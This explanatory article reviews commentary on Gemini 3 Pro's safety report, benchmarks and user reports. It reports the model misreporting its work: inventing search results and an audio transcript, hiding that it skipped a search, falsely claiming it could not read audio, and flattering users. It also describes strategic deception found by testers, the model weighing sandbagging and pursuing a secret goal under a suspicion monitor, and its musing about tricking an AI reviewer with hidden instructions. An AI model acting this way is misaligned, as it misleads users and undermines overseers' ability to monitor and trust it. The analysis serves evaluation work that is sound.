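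Outside testers put the model in situations where it could gain an advantage through deception or sabotage, and checked, among other things, whether it misled users or developers about what it had done. They found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind doesn't describe those circumstances or say how often the model deceived anyone. Its experts accepted that such deception could occur in real use, when the model works as an agent, but they expected it to be rare and described the likely result as "user experience impacts".

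In earlier Google research, Phuong and colleagues argued that a misaligned model would do severe harm mainly by sabotaging code, research or decisions. To succeed, it would need both basic situational awareness and stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans. Gemini 3 Pro falls short on both, so Google concludes that the model's deception is very unlikely to cause severe harm.

Mowshowitz accepted the conclusion but disagreed with the reasoning behind it. He would expect things to go badly with a highly capable, severely misaligned model even if it had no stealth or situational awareness. He also pointed out that even rare and clumsy deception can do plenty of practical harm to people who rely on a model.

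The disagreement is over whether a model has to hide what it is doing to cause great damage. Google's argument is persuasive where people watch the model closely and would stop it if they noticed something wrong. It is weaker where a model has broad permissions and acts faster than anyone checks, or where people notice the deception but keep using the model because it is useful. This makes little difference for Gemini 3 Pro, since both sides thought catastrophe unlikely, but Google would need a stronger argument for a more capable model that behaved the same way.

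### The model's written reasoning

Developers can look for deception by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. This helps only if people can understand the text and it reflects what the model is doing. Google DeepMind reported that 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the answer. Mowshowitz replied that comprehensible reasoning isn't necessarily faithful.

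Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, who developed the measures, agree with Mowshowitz. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), they had an AI model grade each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on whether a person could follow it, and separately on whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. They state that neither grade measures faithfulness, and that the method can't replace tests against a model that is trying to evade its monitors. They graded only correct answers to hard problems, because a model may not need written reasoning for easy ones.

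Nearly every model does well on these measures. Emmons and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 99.81% for comprehensibility, and the lowest-scoring of their five models got 97.33%. Their percentages are average grades rather than shares of transcripts, so Google may have described its own figures loosely. The measures are most useful for detecting a sudden drop in the readability of a new model's reasoning, and Google found no such drop.

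Google DeepMind went further than this in a passage that Mowshowitz doesn't discuss, saying it believes the model's chain of thought "accurately reflects its reasoning in practice" on tasks where reasoning is necessary. It bases this partly on the readable transcripts and partly on how it trained the model. If a developer rewards a model for thoughts that look good, the model may learn to write acceptable thoughts while reasoning in some other way. Google says it calculated rewards without reference to the thoughts, apart from "some minor exceptions" and a penalty for length that teaches the model to reason efficiently.

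Mowshowitz summarized this as Google doing nothing that might impair legibility, which is too generous. Google claims only that its approach creates no significant pressure towards misleading thoughts. A penalty for length could encourage a model to leave steps out, and Google doesn't explain the minor exceptions. The sample Google prints is also a poor illustration, because the question, which of five animals swim better than they fly, is probably too easy to require written reasoning.

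### Signs that the model knew it was being tested

The same transcripts contain several examples of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one challenge, Gemini 3 Pro noted that an instruction was "likely a test" of whether it would change its own settings. In another, it noticed that an email had the wrong time, guessed that this might be "a simulation artifact", and carried on without mentioning it. It also wondered whether the reviewer checking its work was another language model that it could trick with hidden instructions.

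Google DeepMind was looking mainly for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly to avoid appearing dangerous. It found none, but the model did mention sandbagging in a test where Google gave it a secret goal and warned that it would be stopped if its outputs looked suspicious more than twice. After its outputs had been flagged twice, the model considered whether to "'sandbag' and just finish the primary tasks", then decided to keep pursuing the secret goal.

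Google also searched some of the model's outputs from training and found at least one example. The model suspected that a long conversation was meant to check whether it remembered the first instruction. It sometimes became emotional in situations that seemed impossible or contradictory. In one case it wrote "My trust in reality is fading" beside a drawing of someone flipping a table. Users later reported a related habit of doubting the date.

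Mowshowitz quoted these passages under a sarcastic heading about how untroubling they were, but added no analysis. Google DeepMind warns that a model's awareness of oversight during training may make sandbagging more likely. Sandbagging would weaken its conclusions about stealth, because a low score shows a lack of ability only if the model was trying. Google searched for sandbagging manually by reading transcripts, including the model's thoughts, so its confidence in the low scores depends partly on those thoughts faithfully reflecting the model's reasoning.

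## Benchmark scores and users' reports

Google's safety tests covered little of what most people do with a model, so Mowshowitz used public benchmarks and the reactions people posted online in the first few days after its release to judge Gemini 3 Pro in ordinary use. The benchmark scores were among the best any model had achieved. The reactions were more mixed, and his main criticism of the model came from the difference between the two.

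### Scores at release

Pichai and his co-authors reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, without web search or other tools. When Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ran the same test, Gemini 3 Pro got 37% and the next best model got 26%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. Deep Think reached 45.1% at about 100 times the cost, though its ability to run code may explain part of the gain.

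The model was less dominant in coding. It scored 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well models fix problems in real software, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still led. Mowshowitz considered this potentially the most important benchmark. By the time he wrote, OpenAI was claiming 77.9% for a new coding model, GPT-5-Codex-Max. GPT-5.1 also beat Gemini 3 Pro on a few of Artificial Analysis's tests, including one on following precise instructions (74% against 70%).

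Newer models soon beat these scores. Claude Opus 4.5 came out a week later and beat Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench by 0.2 points, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 for less than a dollar per puzzle. Mowshowitz also lists scores of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam for that month's new version of Deep Think.

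### Accuracy and made-up answers

The result that mattered most to Mowshowitz came from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that Artificial Analysis had published two days before Gemini 3 Pro's release. The test has 6,000 short questions on 42 subjects in areas such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The questions are hard enough that only an expert should know the answers, and the model can't look anything up. The model's instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another AI model marks each response as correct (*c*), partly correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or not attempted (*a*).

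Jackson and colleagues calculate three figures from these marks:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right, *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).
- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among everything the model doesn't get right, *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).
- The index is 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*), so a wrong answer cancels out a right one and a refusal counts for nothing.

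The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro got 53% of the questions right, 14 points more than the previous best model, and led the index with a score of 13. Mowshowitz gave the previous best index score as 2, but Claude 4.1 Opus had already scored 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers to 88% of the questions it didn't get right (its hallucination rate), or about 41% of all questions (0.88 × 47%). The remaining 6% includes partly correct answers as well as refusals, so the model hardly ever admitted that it didn't know.

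Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 48%, and Mowshowitz gives 51% for GPT-5.1. The Decoder gives 81% for GPT-5.1, but Jackson and colleagues report that figure for the older GPT-5.

A model can lead on accuracy and still have a high hallucination rate, because accuracy depends mostly on how much the model knows, while the hallucination rate depends on what it does when it doesn't know the answer. Larger models tend to know more, but Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that they don't consistently hallucinate less. The table shows how the figures combine. Those for Claude Opus 4.5 come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article about Artificial Analysis, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

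| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Correct, out of all right or wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 41% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | 33% | 57% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% |

Gemini 3 Pro looks better in the last column than in Mowshowitz's review. When it gave an answer, it was right about as often as the two Claude Opus models, and it answered many more questions. Whether that is an advantage depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Gemini 3 Pro scores higher than both Opus models if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but lower than both if it does twice as much. Mowshowitz prefers a model that sometimes fails to answer to one that misleads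 him, so his complaint makes sense for anyone who can't easily check the answers.

The figures also don't apply to everyday questions, because Artificial Analysis chose questions that leading models find difficult, and most people can let the model search the web. But the figures do qualify Google's announcement. In it, Pichai and his co-authors cited a score of 72.1% on another factual test and credited the model with "a high degree of reliability", though accuracy alone doesn't show what a model does when it lacks the answer.

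Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a hallucination rate of 88%, so Gemini 3 Pro was far more accurate but just as likely to guess when it lacked the right answer. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports a slightly worse rate of 91% for Gemini 3 Flash. Google's later Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 4%, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version of the benchmark from October 2026. The questions changed, so the rates are not exactly comparable, but that can hardly account for a drop of that size.

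### A model trained to please

Mowshowitz saw the made-up answers as one symptom of the model's fixation on its training objectives. In his view, the model tends to answer the question that people in a similar position usually ask, even when the user has asked for something else, and it leaves out details that would spoil a neat story. He thought the same tendency made it so good at benchmarks, where the expected answer is usually the right one.

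When a user named Wyatt suggested that Gemini 3 Pro was being sycophantic, it agreed and called itself "a vast intelligence with no spine". Wyatt had asked it about consciousness and told it to look up research on whether language models can observe their own workings. During the conversation, it went from denying that it was conscious to claiming that it was, and that Google had tortured it in training. Mowshowitz pointed out that a model with no spine would tell Wyatt whatever he seemed to want to hear, so nobody should trust the rest of what it told him. Its description of itself is unreliable for the same reason, so the conversation is evidence that the model gives way under slight pressure, but not that it understands why.

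The strangest reports were about the date. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher with early access, couldn't convince the model that it was 2025. When he showed it news articles and pictures, it accused him of faking them with AI and pointed to details in the images as proof. He then realized he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the date and agreed that it was 2025. Karpathy thought he might have been using an earlier version with outdated instructions, so his experience may not be typical of the released model.

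Alice Blair's case is harder to dismiss. She writes a newsletter about AI and asked the released version of Gemini 3 Pro to edit an issue. Its instructions gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but in its reasoning it treated the date as fictional and GPT-5 as an invented product. It then returned its edits without mentioning any of this. During a routine coding task, Blair also asked it how likely it was that it was being tested, and got answers between 10% and 65%. Google found similar suspicions in its own transcripts.

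The problem persisted into 2026. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, jefftk describes asking the model who led the US Department of War. It answered correctly, but its reasoning dismissed the news reports it had found as "alternate reality or satire". He found that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer after wasting time on the supposed hypothetical. The model's knowledge stops in January 2025, so it has good reason to be unsure of the date, but that doesn't explain why it would reject good evidence.

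Elicit, which makes an AI tool for searching scientific papers, provided some of the few numbers in the users' reports. Andreas Stuhlmüller, one of its founders, reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered about 95% of questions about papers correctly, compared with 90% for Elicit's existing system. But in 6% of cases it wrongly claimed that the paper didn't contain the answer, a mistake the existing system never made. Elicit also found Gemini's summaries less thorough. For example, Gemini mentioned two major trials of hydrocortisone for septic shock that contradict each other, but didn't explain why they differed.

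Mowshowitz treated Elicit's results as evidence of hallucination and of a preference for tidy stories. The hydrocortisone example fits the preference for tidy stories well. The model's false claims that answers were missing fit his interpretation less well, because declining to answer when it should have is almost the opposite of what AA-Omniscience found, which was that the model answered when it should have declined. Elicit didn't say how many questions it used, and it acknowledged that careful prompting might fix the problems.

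Several users reported that the model had invented search results when it could have run a real search. One of them, Teknium, found that it had decided in its reasoning not to search and hadn't told him. Quintin Pope, another commenter, suggested that this happens because AI companies discourage their models from searching too much, to save computing power. Ed Hendel asked for a transcript of an audio file and got an entirely made-up conversation. When he challenged it, the model replied that it couldn't read audio files. Google lists audio among the inputs the model accepts, so either the file never reached it or that reply was also false.

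### The Center for AI Safety's scores

Mowshowitz also quoted Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group. Hendrycks reported that Gemini 3 Pro did worse than GPT, Claude and Grok on jailbreaks, help with bioweapons, overconfidence, deception and harmful actions as an agent. The center averages six tests into a Risk Index from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Gemini 3 Pro came ninth, although it was first on the group's rankings for ability with text and images. Claude Opus 4.5, released a week later, had the lowest average, 33.6.

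This ranking is better evidence than individual anecdotes because the group gave every model the same tests. Only two of the six tests bear directly on Mowshowitz's argument. One compares the model's stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam with its accuracy, and the other, called MASK, measures how easily pressure can make a model lie. The others cover questions about dangerous biology, resistance to jailbreaks, and unethical or harmful behaviour in text-based games. A model could rank badly because it helps with too many dangerous requests and still be honest with ordinary users. Hendrycks's mention of overconfidence and deception supports Mowshowitz, but the overall rank is weak evidence about flattery or invented facts.

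### Favourable reports

Many users had a much better experience. Nathan Labenz, an AI podcast host, used an early version while trying to understand his son's cancer diagnosis and treatment. He called it brilliant and "not afraid to tell you when you're wrong", though he still checked difficult questions against GPT-5 Pro. Another user asked three models to cross-reference dozens of pages from an obscure video game wiki. Claude ran out of time and ChatGPT made things up, but Gemini got the right answer within seconds. A commenter on Mowshowitz's first post asked the model seven science questions and marked six answers correct and one partly correct.

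Anca Dragan, who helps lead safety and alignment work on Google's models, wrote that her favourite thing about Gemini 3 was that it told her what she needed to hear instead of just cheering her on. Pichai and his co-authors also claimed "reduced sycophancy", but gave no figures. Google's staff had an interest in the launch going well. Their claim doesn't necessarily contradict Mowshowitz, since the model could flatter people less than its predecessor and still do it too much.

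In his first post, Mowshowitz called the model prone to flattery. In the second, he wrote that he hadn't noticed a problem, though others had, and that he had learned to phrase his questions neutrally. But when he tried conversing with it instead of giving it tasks, he found it as sycophantic as Wyatt had. One user complained that the model had called his hobbyist code "world class". *Vibe Check* (2025), from the technology publication Every, found the model dependable and surprisingly funny, but prone to overreaching. In a passage that Willison quotes, Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, praised it as a digital colleague that still needs someone to check its work.

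Several people independently described invented search results, and it is hard to believe that all of them are wrong, but replies like these can't show how often the behaviour happens. People with unremarkable experiences are less likely to post, and Mowshowitz chose which posts to include. The users also gave the model different tasks through different apps, some of which add their own instructions. However, he gathers reactions to most major releases in much the same way, and he hadn't seen made-up answers become such a common complaint with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. That comparison is rough, but it is more informative than any single report.

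### Did Google train the model too hard on tests?

Mowshowitz described Gemini 3 Pro as "benchmarkmaxed". He meant that it was too focused on what its training rewarded, not that Google had cheated, and he believed the scores were real.

One worry about benchmark scores is that a model has seen the test questions during training. Many test designers put a canary string, a unique series of characters, in their documents so that developers can exclude them from training data. Gemini 3 Pro can reproduce one of these strings, so its training data must have included at least some documents containing it. Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company doesn't filter for the string. It searches for the text of the test questions instead.

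Blair argued in *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a follow-up to her first post about Gemini 3, that Google's method was the weaker one. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that it was stronger, because it also catches questions that people have copied to other websites without the string. Google's method is better at finding exact questions, but it can miss discussions of a test or examples of models taking it. Google could easily use both methods, as Mowshowitz recommended. Gemini isn't the only model able to reproduce the string, since Claude Opus 4.5 can too, as could GPT-4 and earlier Claude models.

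Neither method would catch training on material that closely resembles a test without copying it. Karpathy warned about this and thought companies were under strong pressure to do it. Such training is unlikely to explain the AA-Omniscience result, because the test was two days old when Google released the model and 90% of its questions are private.

Mowshowitz's larger claim, that training caused the bad behaviour, is a conjecture. Blair speculated that too much training on tests had taught the model to suspect a test everywhere, and that Google left the problem alone because it raised scores. Mowshowitz called the link to the model's hallucinations plausible. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so training for high scores also rewards guesses, which could reasonably explain at least the model's guessing. Jackson and colleagues make the same argument about AI models in general.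 But Anthropic faces the same benchmarks, and its models guess much less, so the pressure to score well can't be the whole explanation. To settle the question, Google would have to disclose what it rewarded, or train similar models with and without the suspect tasks and compare them.

### His advice and later verdicts

Mowshowitz recommended Gemini 3 Pro to people who wanted raw intelligence or the best chance of a correct answer. He also preferred it for creative writing, humour and learning about established subjects. For serious coding he advised trying several models, and he expected Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex to be the best choice. He told users to be more careful about which answers they trusted and to put extra effort into their prompts. He also suggested saving an instruction against "AI slop", his term for padded, formulaic writing, because doing so had worked for him.

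Mowshowitz made Gemini 3 Pro his default "at least for now", but used Claude Sonnet 4.5 whenever he knew it could do the job, because he found it more pleasant and more trustworthy. He would have preferred Claude or even ChatGPT for most purposes if they had been as capable. This helps explain why he switched so readily to Claude Opus 4.5 when it arrived. In January 2026, he wrote in *AI #151* that Opus 4.5 had made Claude's browser extension the best of its kind. Two weeks later, in *AI #153*, he wrote that he couldn't understand why Gemini was "so persistently not useful" for tasks that should have suited Google, such as work in its own spreadsheets.

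Mowshowitz did not go back to using Gemini regularly after Gemini 3.1 Pro came out. He summed up the usual reaction as "It's a Gemini model", and the comments he collected described many of the old faults. One user complained that it started coding without asking for the context it needed. Another praised its intelligence but reported formulaic language, empty responses and occasional outbursts of existential dread. Others found it better at using tools, and several admired its graphics. Mowshowitz had a paid Google AI Ultra subscription at the time but almost never used it, and kept it only because he writes about AI full time.
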